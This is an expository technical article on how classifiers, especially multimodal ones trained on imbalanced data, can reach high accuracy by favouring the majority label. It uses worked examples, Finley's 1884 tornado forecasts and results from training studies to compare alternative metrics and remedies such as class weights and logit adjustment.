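# Majority-Class Shortcuts and Misleading Accuracy in Multimodal Classifiers on Imbalanced Data

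## How a classifier can score well by ignoring its inputs

A classifier is a program that gives each item one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "angry", "sad" or "neutral" for a spoken sentence. Researchers usually build one by machine learning, adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels that people gave to a set of training items. They then run it on other items and score it by how often it is right. That score is misleading when most items have the same label. If 95 of every 100 moles in a test set are benign, a program that returns "benign" for every photograph is right 95% of the time. This majority-class shortcut is especially easy to overlook in classifiers that take several kinds of input at once, because a high score seems to confirm that combining the inputs worked.

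In practice, a modality is one kind of input, such as text, images, audio or a table of measurements. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, define the word as the way in which something happens or is experienced, and call a research problem multimodal when it includes several modalities.

Combining modalities is called fusion, and *Employing Multimodal Machine Learning for Stress Detection* (2023) gives formulas for its two basic designs. In early fusion, a single model *h* takes all the inputs *v*₁ to *v*ₘ together and predicts *p* = *h*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ). In late fusion, each input has its own model, and a function *F* combines their outputs into *p* = *F*(*h*₁(*v*₁), …, *h*ₘ(*v*ₘ)). *F* can be as simple as summation, averaging or majority voting, all listed in *Multimodal Classification via Modal-Aware Interactive Enhancement* (2024), which also describes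 hybrid designs that mix early and late fusion.

Neither formula requires *p* to change when an input changes. A function *h* that returns "benign" for every input satisfies the first. An *F* that passes on the output of *h*₁ and discards the rest satisfies the second. A fusion model's architecture shows which inputs could affect the output, but finding out which ones do requires measurement.

### Three models and 1,000 clips

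In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 short video clips with sound, each showing one person speaking, annotators have labeled 900 clips "calm" and 100 "distressed". The class prior, meaning the share of each label before anyone sees an input, is 90% calm and 10% distressed, so "calm" is the majority label.

Model A outputs "calm" for every clip. Model B labels 60 of the 100 distressed clips correctly, but it also labels 90 calm clips "distressed". Model C outputs "distressed" for one clip in ten, chosen at random.

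A confusion matrix counts the examples with each combination of predicted and true label. The table below has predictions in the rows and true labels in the columns, as in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024); other works swap the two. The counts for C are averages over many runs.

| Model and output | Truly calm | Truly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| A: "calm" | 900 | 100 |
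| A: "distressed" | 0 | 0 |
| B: "calm" | 810 | 40 |
| B: "distressed" | 90 | 60 |
| C: "calm" | 810 | 90 |
| C: "distressed" | 90 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that a model labels correctly. A gets 900 of 1,000 right, or 90%. B gets 810 + 60 = 870, or 87%. C can expect 810 + 10 = 820, or 82%.

Recall and precision are calculated separately for each class. Recall is the share of a class's items that the model labels correctly. B correctly labels 60 of the 100 "distressed" items, so its recall for that class is 60%. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. B predicts "distressed" 150 times and is right 60 times, so its precision is 40%. For C, both figures are 10%. A never predicts "distressed", so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

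Only B's outputs give any information about the clips. From the class prior alone, the chance that a given clip is distressed is 10%. If B outputs "distressed", that chance rises to 40%, and if B outputs "calm", it falls to 40 in 850, a little under 5%. C's output leaves it at 10% either way (10 of 100, or 90 of 900), and A's output also leaves it at 10% because it never varies. A and C are prior-only classifiers, meaning their outputs do not depend on the input. Yet A has the highest accuracy of the three, because accuracy gives every clip the same weight and nine in ten are calm.

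Researchers call this the accuracy paradox. In *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014) explain that a model with lower accuracy can have more predictive power than one with higher accuracy. Their simplest case is a classifier that assigns everything to a dominant class, but they also find the paradox where classes are nearly balanced. In a contest to identify which of five kinds of video a person was watching from magnetic recordings of the brain, the winning entry had an accuracy of 68.0%. By their measure of the information that passes from true labels to predictions, an entry with 62.2% accuracy was better. It separated the short clips from the long ones more cleanly, and its mistakes tended to stay within the right group.

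A's 90% is the majority-class baseline for this test set, also called the no-information rate. B does not beat that baseline on accuracy, but its outputs do carry information about the labels. Drummond and Holte argue in *Severe Class Imbalance* that a classifier must appreciably outperform a trivial solution, such as always choosing the majority class, to be useful at all. B fails that standard on accuracy, but they also consider misclassification cost, and on that measure B can outperform A. Suppose one missed distressed clip does as much harm as *k* false alarms. A's mistakes then do as much harm as 100*k* false alarms and B's as much as 40*k* + 90, so B does less harm whenever *k* is above 1.5. For a system that alerts a nurse, *k* is presumably far higher. B's outputs carry the same information about a clip whichever measure is used.

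### Three different shortcuts

B's confusion matrix shows that its outputs depend on something in the clips, but not what that something is. B might combine words, face and voice, as its designers hoped, or it might use much less information. People often confuse three ways of using less, though changing the inputs affects each one differently. Suppose that each clip also comes with a written transcript, which the model receives as a separate input, so that we can change the text as well as the picture and sound.

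The crudest shortcut is to use the class prior. A still outputs "calm" after someone rewrites the transcript, swaps the picture and replaces the voice with silence. C's label may change from one run to the next, but it changes just as often when the clip stays the same. Researchers say a trained model has collapsed to the majority class when it gives the majority label to all or nearly all items.

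A conditional prior is the share of each label within a group of items that a model can easily recognise. The standard examples come from visual question answering, where a program answers a written question about a picture. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites figures for an early dataset in which "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". A model can learn the usual answer for each opening and never use the picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models doing roughly this, answering "white" to questions that begin "what color is the" because white was a common answer in training. The objects mentioned in a question can also serve as a cue. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined a depth-perception test in which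 models must pick the closer of two objects. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

A conditional prior can beat the majority-class baseline, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 clips have transcripts opening with the words "Emergency services", and that 60 of those clips are distressed, compared with 40 of the other 900. A model that outputs "distressed" for the first group and "calm" for the second gets 60 + 860 = 920 clips right. Its accuracy of 92% is higher than A's and B's. Its outputs carry information about the labels, but they depend only on whether the transcript opens with those two words, not on the speaker's face or voice.

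A model takes the single-modality shortcut when it uses one modality to solve a task that was designed to need several. For example, a model that uses only sound might detect a trembling voice, which is good evidence of distress. Its predicted label can change when the sound changes, but not when only the picture or transcript changes. Such a model may have learned a great deal, but it hasn't learned to combine inputs.

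| What the model uses | Transcript changed | Picture changed | Sound changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Conditional prior, from the transcript's opening words | Effect only if the opening changes | No effect | No effect |
| Sound only | No effect | No effect | Label can change |
| All three inputs | Label can change | Label can change | Label can change |

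In real data the last two shortcuts overlap, since the cue behind a conditional prior often comes from a single modality. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) measured how well each simple strategy answers questions about simulated houses. On the EQA dataset, always giving the most common answer was right 19.8% of the time in houses the models had not seen in training. A model with only the images reached 44.2%, a model with only the question 48.8%, and the full model 64.0%. Comparing the full model with the majority-class baseline alone would therefore attribute a gain of 44 points to fusion, although the question-only model already gains 29 of them. Much of that 29-point gain looks like a conditional prior, since half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were "grey".

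The results were very different on another dataset in the same study, IQUAD V1, whose makers had randomised the scenes to weaken such regularities. Guessing within each question type gives 41.7% on average. The question-only model scored exactly that, and the image-only model reached only 43.5%. The full model reached 88.3%, so its score on this dataset does depend on having both inputs.

A model can succeed using a single modality for reasons unrelated to label frequencies in the test. Brown and colleagues distinguish statistical shortcuts, which come from regularities in a test's own questions and answers, from knowledge-based ones, which come from what a model learned earlier. For example, anyone who knows the usual size of kitchen appliances can make a fair guess at "How tall is the refrigerator?" without a picture. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, correctly answered 52.3% of the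 multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy test with images, without seeing the images. Training a text-only model on part of MMMU did little to help it answer the rest, so Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success mostly to prior knowledge.

### Why multimodal tasks are exposed

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno note that skewed labels are common in samples from nature, and many popular uses of multimodal classifiers involve looking for something rare. Hate speech is an extreme case. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that its mean prevalence in representative samples of tweets across languages is about 0.29%. A program that labeled every tweet as not hateful would be right about 99.7% of the time on such a sample.

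Medical data can come close to that. The SIIM-ISIC 2020 collection, which *Double-Condensing Attention Condenser* uses to train a skin-cancer detector, pairs images of skin lesions with the lesion's location and the patient's age and sex. Only 584 of its 33,126 images show malignant lesions, so a classifier that labels every image benign is 98.2% accurate. The imbalance may be even greater outside the clinic. Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *The SLICE-3D dataset*, point out that dermatologists mostly take such close-up images of lesions that already look atypical, which leaves ordinary benign ones under-represented.

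Emotion datasets are less imbalanced, but their rare labels are often the interesting ones. The test set of MELD (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of clips from the television series *Friends*, has 2,610 utterances. Of these, 1,256 are neutral and only 50 express fear, so a model that never outputs "fear" loses less than two percentage points of accuracy. Poria and colleagues remark that most models give the majority label to short utterances such as "yeah" or "okay", whose emotion is hard to tell from text alone. About 42% of the utterances in MELD are shorter than five words.

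The classroom dataset DAiSEE contains only webcam video, so it is not multimodal, but it has the same kind of imbalance. Li (2026) reports in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* that 77.2% of clips have the lowest level of frustration and 66.7% have the lowest level of confusion. Of the eleven methods Li compares, the one with the best average accuracy behaves almost like model A, detecting 14.8% of the clips with frustration and 10.9% of those with confusion.

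In deception detection, a classifier can exploit how labels vary with the type of remark, as well as the overall class imbalance. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which players lie about their secret roles, and labels each utterance true, false or neutral. Neutral utterances dominate. Among questions, and among remarks with no persuasive purpose, over 90% make no claim that anyone could check, so a classifier can often predict the label from the type of remark alone.

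The other risk comes from how people read the scores. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026) observe in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* that researchers usually judge a fusion model by its combined score and so assume that every part of it learned something useful. They rebuilt AudioFuse, an existing classifier that receives each heart recording as both a raw waveform and a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time). The spectrogram branch held 72% of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but blanking that branch's input changed the score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had not collapsed to the majority label, since it separated normal from abnormal recordings well, but it did so using only the waveform branch, and the combined score did not show this.

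Similar doubts apply well beyond heart sounds. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested models on seven image-and-text tasks by removing the part of their predictions that depended on interactions between image and text. In many cases performance barely fell, even where the more complex model had outperformed a simpler one. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) found no reliable gains from complex fusion methods and suggested that the single-modality parts may drive performance. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), recent analyses still find that vision-language models rely heavily on regularities in language.

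Accuracy is still the usual metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) found it in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Checking each class separately is an easy precaution. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports accuracy for each of seven actions in clips with sound, because overall accuracy cannot reveal a collapse, and finds that none of the methods it tested had collapsed.

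## Why accuracy and training both favour the majority label

Model A labels every clip "calm", yet it beat model B on accuracy. Splitting accuracy up by class shows why. Let *π*ₖ be the share of class *k* in the test set and *R*ₖ the model's recall for that class. Out of *n* items, *π*ₖ*n* belong to class *k*, and the model labels *R*ₖ*π*ₖ*n* of them correctly. Adding up the classes and dividing by *n* gives

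accuracy = *π*₁*R*₁ + *π*₂*R*₂ + … + *π*ₖ*R*ₖ.

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) describe two-class accuracy as a mean of the two recalls, weighted by how common each class is. For A the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. One point of recall on calm clips changes accuracy as much as nine points on distressed clips. B's recall is 60 points higher than A's on distressed clips, which adds 6 points of accuracy, but 10 points lower on calm clips, which subtracts 9.

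The same sum gives the highest expected accuracy a prior-only classifier can reach. Such a classifier gives label *k* to a fixed share *q*ₖ of items, whatever they contain, so its recall for class *k* is *q*ₖ. Its expected accuracy is the average of the class shares weighted by the *q*ₖ, so it can't exceed the largest class share. Always giving the majority label reaches that maximum. Guessing in the true proportions, as model C does, has an expected accuracy of only 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

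With two classes, a model beats this baseline only if its precision for the rare class exceeds 50%. Each of A's labels that is changed to "distressed" adds one correct label if the change is right and removes one if it is wrong, so accuracy rises only if more than half of the changes are right. B's precision is 40%. A classifier can have high recall for both classes and still fall below the baseline. In a worked example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier finds 80 of 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 90 of 900 negative ones, so its recalls are 80% and 90%. But only 80 of its 170 flags are right, and its accuracy of 89% is a point lower than it would be if it flagged nothing.

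### The 9-to-1 threshold

Suppose a model gives each clip a probability of distress and must choose a label. If the probabilities are right, the chance that a label is correct is its probability, so picking the more probable label for every clip maximises expected accuracy. With two classes, that means outputting "distressed" only when its probability is above 0.5.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence this takes:

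odds of distress, given the clip = (0.1 / 0.9) × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the clip's features are among distressed clips than among calm ones. The odds of distress start at 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 9 before "distressed" becomes the better guess. If the speaker's voice trembles in 60% of distressed clips and 10% of calm ones, trembling has a likelihood ratio of 6. It raises the odds to 6 to 9 and the probability of distress from 0.1 to 0.4, so "calm" is still more likely to be right.

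Suppose a model D has learned this. The voice trembles in 150 of the 1,000 clips, 60 distressed and 90 calm, and D gives each of them a probability of distress of 0.4. It gives the other 850 a probability of 40/850, or about 0.05. These probabilities are correct, but if D always outputs the more probable label, it labels all 1,000 clips "calm" and its confusion matrix is identical to A's. If we lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, D labels the 150 trembling clips "distressed" and its confusion matrix becomes identical to B's. Constant labels therefore don't prove that the underlying scores are constant, so we have to check the scores themselves.

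The 0.5 threshold minimises harm only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed distressed clip does as much harm as *k* false alarms, the threshold that minimises harm is 1/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 1.5 this is 0.4, which is why B overtakes A at that value.

Many real datasets are more imbalanced than 9 to 1. In the MELD test set, neutral utterances outnumber fearful ones by about 25 to 1, so the evidence must favour fear by more than that ratio for it to be the more likely label. For the skin lesions in SIIM-ISIC 2020, the evidence must favour "malignant" by nearly 56 to 1. A model could therefore learn a lot about either rare class and still never predict it.

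### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps who made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. From March to May he predicted twice a day whether conditions in each district favoured tornadoes. Combining all his forecasts gives this table:

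| Forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time ((28 + 2,680) / 2,803). A month after he published his results, the journal *Science* printed a letter signed "G". G wrote that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and average fully 95% (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). The geologist G. K. Gilbert made the same point the next month. (Beh suspects that he was G, but knows of no proof.) Gilbert calculated that forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time.

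Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases, but in 28% of the cases where he forecast one and in under 0.9% of the others. Someone issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would have been right about twice, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from an Australian weather research centre. Finley was right 28 times. He was about 21 times as likely to forecast a tornado when one occurred as when none did. Because tornadoes were so rare, this likelihood ratio had to exceed 54 for his forecasts to be more accurate than always forecasting no tornado.

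His results for separate periods, which Murphy reprints, show the precision test at work. The last column below is calculated from the same counts.

| Period | Tornado forecasts | Correct | Finley's accuracy | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 (14%) | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 (44%) | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 10 | 8 (80%) | 98.6% | 97.5% |
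| May, 16 hours | 22 | 3 (14%) | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Finley was more accurate than a constant forecast of "no tornado" only in his eight-hour forecasts for May, the one group in which more than half of his tornado forecasts were correct. He also predicted tornadoes least often in that group.

Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult. He proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy successes, where no tornado was forecast or observed, and dividing the 28 hits by the 123 cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. This gives 0.228. He then subtracted the hits expected by chance, about 1.8, from both the 28 and the 123, and got 0.216. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on both measures.

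The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different approach in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a fraction *i* of the questions and that an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "tornado" a fraction *j* of the time regardless of the weather. When there is a tornado, the two together say so with frequency *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*. When there isn't, they still say "tornado" with frequency (1 − *i*)*j*. Subtracting the second frequency from the first leaves *i*, so Peirce could calculate it directly from Finley's table:

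*i* = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

Finley's record looks like that of a forecaster who knows the answer 52% of the time and guesses otherwise. Any forecaster who relies only on the prior gets *i* = 0, apart from luck, because the two frequencies are then equal. The measure *i* is still used under several names.

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's overall percentage for chance and got 0.355, but he denied that the result had any scientific value. He thought it was a fallacy to average the success rates of such different kinds of prediction at all, and wrote that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

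### What the loss rewards

Accuracy is a poor guide for training a neural network, because a tiny change in the network's parameters usually changes none of its predicted labels. Programmers instead minimise a loss, a number that changes smoothly with the predicted probabilities. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, also called log loss. If the model gives the true label a probability *p*, the loss for that item is −ln *p*.

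Suppose that the inputs are useless, or that the network has not yet learned to use them. It then outputs the same probabilities *q*ₖ for every item, and its average loss is −Σ *π*ₖ ln *q*ₖ. To find the best constant output, compare this with the loss from outputting the class shares themselves:

−Σ *π*ₖ ln *q*ₖ − (−Σ *π*ₖ ln *π*ₖ) = −Σ *π*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*π*ₖ) ≥ −Σ *π*ₖ(*q*ₖ/*π*ₖ − 1) = 0.

The inequality holds because ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, and the last sum is zero because both the *q*ₖ and the *π*ₖ add up to one. So no constant output gives a lower loss than the class shares. Their loss, −Σ *π*ₖ ln *π*ₖ, is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are without the input.

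A network that starts by giving both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Learning only that 90% of the 1,000 clips are calm cuts the loss by more than half, to 0.325, which is the entropy of the labels. Giving "calm" a probability of 99% would raise the loss again, to 0.470. Cross-entropy therefore favours probabilities that match the label frequencies, and the final step of picking the more probable label turns "90% calm" into "calm" every time.

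The loss can also distinguish between models with the same accuracy. A network that outputs 90% for every clip and model D are both 90% accurate, but the network has a loss of 0.325 and model D has a loss of 0.262. A loss on held-out data that stays close to the label entropy is a reason to suspect that a network has learned little beyond the class shares.

### Learning the class shares first

Even networks that could eventually do better tend to start with the constant solution, giving the same output for every input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that networks first match the average of the labels while ignoring the inputs. One cause is the bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that a network adds regardless of the input. Every training item contributes to their updates, so they change quickly.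 With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes each output-layer bias in proportion to the class's share of the training data minus the average probability the network currently gives that class, so the change is zero only when the two match.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that simplified linear networks with bias terms, trained to minimise squared error, learn the constant solution first. They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Even convolutional networks without bias terms showed it when learning to recognise handwritten digits, because the features that digit images share act like a bias term. The effect vanished when the researchers removed this overlap by moving each digit class to its own region of a larger image. People learning a matching task over three days also showed an early bias towards the constant solution. In these experiments,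 the learners later moved past it and learned to tell the inputs apart.

Class imbalance can make it last much longer. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, split that direction into one part for each class. Call the gradients of the two classes' losses *g*₁ (majority) and *g*₂ (minority). A step of size *η* moves the parameters by −*η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂), which changes the minority class's loss by about

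−*η* |*g*₂|² (1 + *C* cos *α*),

where *C* = |*g*₁|/|*g*₂| and *α* is the angle between the gradients. The minority loss falls only if cos *α* is greater than −1/*C*. With balanced classes of equal difficulty, *C* is about 1, and the condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, however, *C* is roughly proportional to the imbalance. If it is 9, the minority loss rises as soon as the angle passes 96 degrees, and if it is 60, the limit is 91 degrees. Even a slight conflict between the classes then goes in the majority's favour.

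In one experiment, the majority class had 60 times as many training items as the minority class. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall rose to 1 for the majority class and fell to 0 for the minority class. About 200 epochs later, the network was still not learning the minority class. By then, a second network trained on the same data, but with the two classes' gradients rescaled to equal length, had already performed better than the first network did at any point in 3,500 epochs.

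Rescaling the gradients did not prevent the drop when Francazi and colleagues used small random batches, as most people do. Such a batch has very few minority items, so their average gradient often points in the wrong direction, and rescaling changes only its length. Putting equal numbers of each class in every batch did prevent the drop.

The drop in minority-class recall is common, but severe imbalance doesn't always cause it. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. Majority-class recall reached 99% within three epochs, while minority-class recall generally fell to zero before recovering. One exception had 110 majority items for each minority item, but its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same pace. That fits the threshold argument, since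 well-separated classes produce likelihood ratios far above 110 to 1. The drop was also absent in another dataset that was just as imbalanced but had more than 1,290 minority items. It did occur in a dataset with a ratio of only 36 to 1, which had just seven minority items.

Almost all of these networks eventually fitted their training data, including the rare items. But on new data they generally recognised the minority class less well than the majority class, and the gap was widest where the imbalance was greatest. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the rare items, learning details of them that did not carry over to others. A network can therefore recover from the early collapse in training and still miss most rare cases in a test.

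### One modality at a time

Combining modalities can also delay learning, even when no class is rare. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) studied networks that receive two modalities and predict a number. Networks that combined the modalities in the first layer learned both almost together, while those that combined them later learned one first and went through a plateau using only that one before learning the other.

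For late fusion they derived how long this takes. Suppose that the target is simply the sum of one number from each modality, that A's number varies twice as widely as B's, and that the two have a correlation *ρ* of zero or more. Their formula then reduces to

time to learn B / time to learn A = 1 + 3/(1 − *ρ*²).

If the modalities are uncorrelated, the network takes four times as long to learn B as A. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes five times as long, and at 0.9 nearly 17 times. The plateau grows because A already provides much of what B would contribute. If the correlation is perfect, B is redundant and the network never learns it.

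The network does not always learn the more useful modality first. If modality A has twice the standard deviation of modality B but only 0.4 times its weight in the target, and the two are uncorrelated, then A accounts for 39% of the target's variance. The network still learns A first, because learning speed depends on the covariance between input and target.

These formulas apply to linear networks, but Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in ordinary ones. They trained five-layer networks to recognise a digit from two images, either of which might be noisy. With fusion in the first layer, the second modality took 1.3 times as long to learn as the first. With fusion in the last layer, it took 6.4 times as long. In convolutional networks, this ratio rose less, from 1.04 to 2.5. However, late fusion worked better on a task where the two modalities needed different kinds of processing.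 Late-fusion networks always succeeded, while early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the simpler modality.

A long plateau can become permanent when training data are scarce. With 70 training examples and 100 input values per example, the late-fusion network began to overfit the first modality before it had learned the second. Stopping training when error on new data was lowest left the network using only the first modality. Training it for longer allowed it to learn the second but harmed its use of the first.

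A network on such a plateau has taken the single-modality shortcut, which differs from collapsing to the majority class but can cause it on imbalanced data. Suppose that one clip in ten shows distress, that sound can give evidence of at most 6 to 1 for distress, and that the picture can independently add evidence of 3 to 1. Together they reach 18 to 1, which makes the probability of distress two in three, and the model outputs "distressed". While the model uses only sound, the probability never exceeds two in five, so it labels every clip "calm", as a network that had learned nothing might.

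### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, programmers regularly save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and test each one on a validation set that they keep out of training. They keep the checkpoint with the best score. Many also use early stopping, which ends training when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs. If the score is accuracy, both habits can favour a collapsed model. Suppose that the 1,000 clips are the validation set and that a network develops like this:

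| Checkpoint | Calm clips right (of 900) | Distressed clips right (of 100) | Accuracy | Average of the two recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Epoch 10 | 810 | 60 | 87% | 75% |
| Epoch 30 | 850 | 70 | 92% | 82% |

The network's accuracy falls when it starts to recognise distress, and stays below its starting point until the network's precision on distress passes 50%. If training stops after ten epochs without an improvement in accuracy, the programmer keeps the copy from epoch 2 and never sees epoch 30. Mustapha and colleagues used the same rule in a follow-up experiment, but they had balanced the training data first. On unbalanced data, the rule could easily end training during a phase like the one Francazi and colleagues observed, when the network failed to learn the minority class for about 200 epochs.

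Choosing the checkpoint by the average of the two recalls avoids the problem in this example. Validation loss might too, since it can fall while the predicted labels stay the same. *Don't stop me now* (2026) examines how the choice of validation criterion affects checkpoint selection and early stopping. It evaluates models by accuracy, MCC (the correlation between predicted and true labels) and macro-F1, which weights every class equally.

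### Class weights and logit adjustment

Another approach is to multiply each item's loss by a weight *ω*ₖ for its class, usually proportional to 1/*π*ₖ, so that mistakes on rare classes count for more. If the inputs are uninformative, the best constant output is proportional to *ω*ₖ*π*ₖ, which with these weights is the same for every class. For the clips, it is 50% calm and 50% distressed. The weights add no information about the inputs, but the network can no longer reduce its loss by favouring the majority label.

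With informative inputs, the weights cancel the class shares in Bayes' rule. The network's output odds then equal the likelihood ratio, and it labels a clip "distressed" whenever the evidence favours distress, even slightly. For a trembling voice, the output rises from 0.4 to 6/7, or 0.86, and model D assigns the same labels as model B. Smaller weights have a smaller effect. If distressed clips count three times as much as calm ones, the likelihood ratio needed for the label "distressed" falls from 9:1 to 3:1. Full weights can over-correct for many purposes, because a ratio of 1.5:1 is then enough for that label, although only one in seven such clips is distressed. The outputs also stop being probabilities for the original mix of clips, so an output of 0.86 does not mean an 86% chance of distress.

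Weights do this in theory, with unlimited data, but they often do less in large networks. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, so each item's loss is close to zero and multiplying it by a weight changes little. In their simplified model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, but they learn the classes at different speeds. Without weights, learning to distinguish two majority classes is faster than learning to distinguish two minority classes by a factor of about √*R*, where *R* is the imbalance ratio, and weights even out these speeds.

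They illustrated this with images of four digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. Weights therefore help most when training stops early. Weights based on class counts have a related limit, according to Francazi and colleagues, because the gap between the classes' gradients follows the counts only at the start of training.

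Logit adjustment corrects for the class shares without retraining. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the method, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. For a clip with a trembling voice, D's logit for "distressed" minus its logit for "calm" is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Subtracting the log shares adds ln 9 = 2.20 to this difference, giving 1.79 = ln 6, so the adjusted scores favour "distressed" by 6 to 1, which is the likelihood ratio. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) adds a setting *τ*, which controls the trade-off between ordinary error and error averaged equally over the classes. If we multiply the log shares by *τ* before subtracting them, D predicts "distressed"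 when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9 to the power 1 − *τ*. This threshold is 9 when *τ* = 0, 3 when *τ* = 0.5, and 1 when *τ* = 1.

The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) reports a proof that this kind of adjustment minimises the average error per class, but under conditions that real models may not meet. The original scores must reflect the true probabilities in the training data, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. Items within each class must also have the same distribution in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that this is doubtful for rare classes, where a handful of training items may not represent the rest.

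The adjustment also cannot add information that the scores lack. If a network gives every clip a 90% probability of being calm, subtracting the log shares leaves "calm" and "distressed" tied for all 1,000 clips.

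## What each metric gives a classifier that knows only the label frequencies

Most metrics other than accuracy rank model B above model A, but some separate the two widely and others hardly at all. These metrics also give different scores to a classifier that uses no inputs. A macro-F1 of 0.50 or a Brier score of 0.09 is hard to judge without knowing that a prior-only classifier can get the same scores on the 1,000 clips.

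### Metrics for predicted labels

The formulas below treat "distressed" as the positive class. TP (true positives) is the number of distressed clips a model labels "distressed", and FN (false negatives) is the number it labels "calm". FP (false positives) is the number of calm clips it labels "distressed", and TN (true negatives) is the number it labels "calm". For B, these are 60, 40, 90 and 810. *π* is the share of clips that are distressed, here 0.1, and *q* is the share that a prior-only classifier labels "distressed".

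Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls. A prior-only classifier has a recall of *q* for distressed clips and 1 − *q* for calm ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever *q* is. Youden's J is the sum of the recalls minus one, so the same classifier scores zero. Peirce calculated the same quantity, as *i*, for Finley's tornado forecasts. Opitz explains it as a betting game in which a player stakes one coin on each prediction and a bookmaker pays fair odds on correct ones, here 10 coins for a distressed clip and 10/9 for a calm one. Betting on A's predictions returns the 1,000 coins staked, and so does betting on C's, on average. Betting on B's returns 810 × 10/9 + 60 × 10 = 1,500.

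F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). A prior-only classifier has an expected precision of *π* and a recall of *q*, so its F1 is about 2*πq*/(*π* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so the best prior-only strategy is to label every clip "distressed", which gives an F1 of 0.18.

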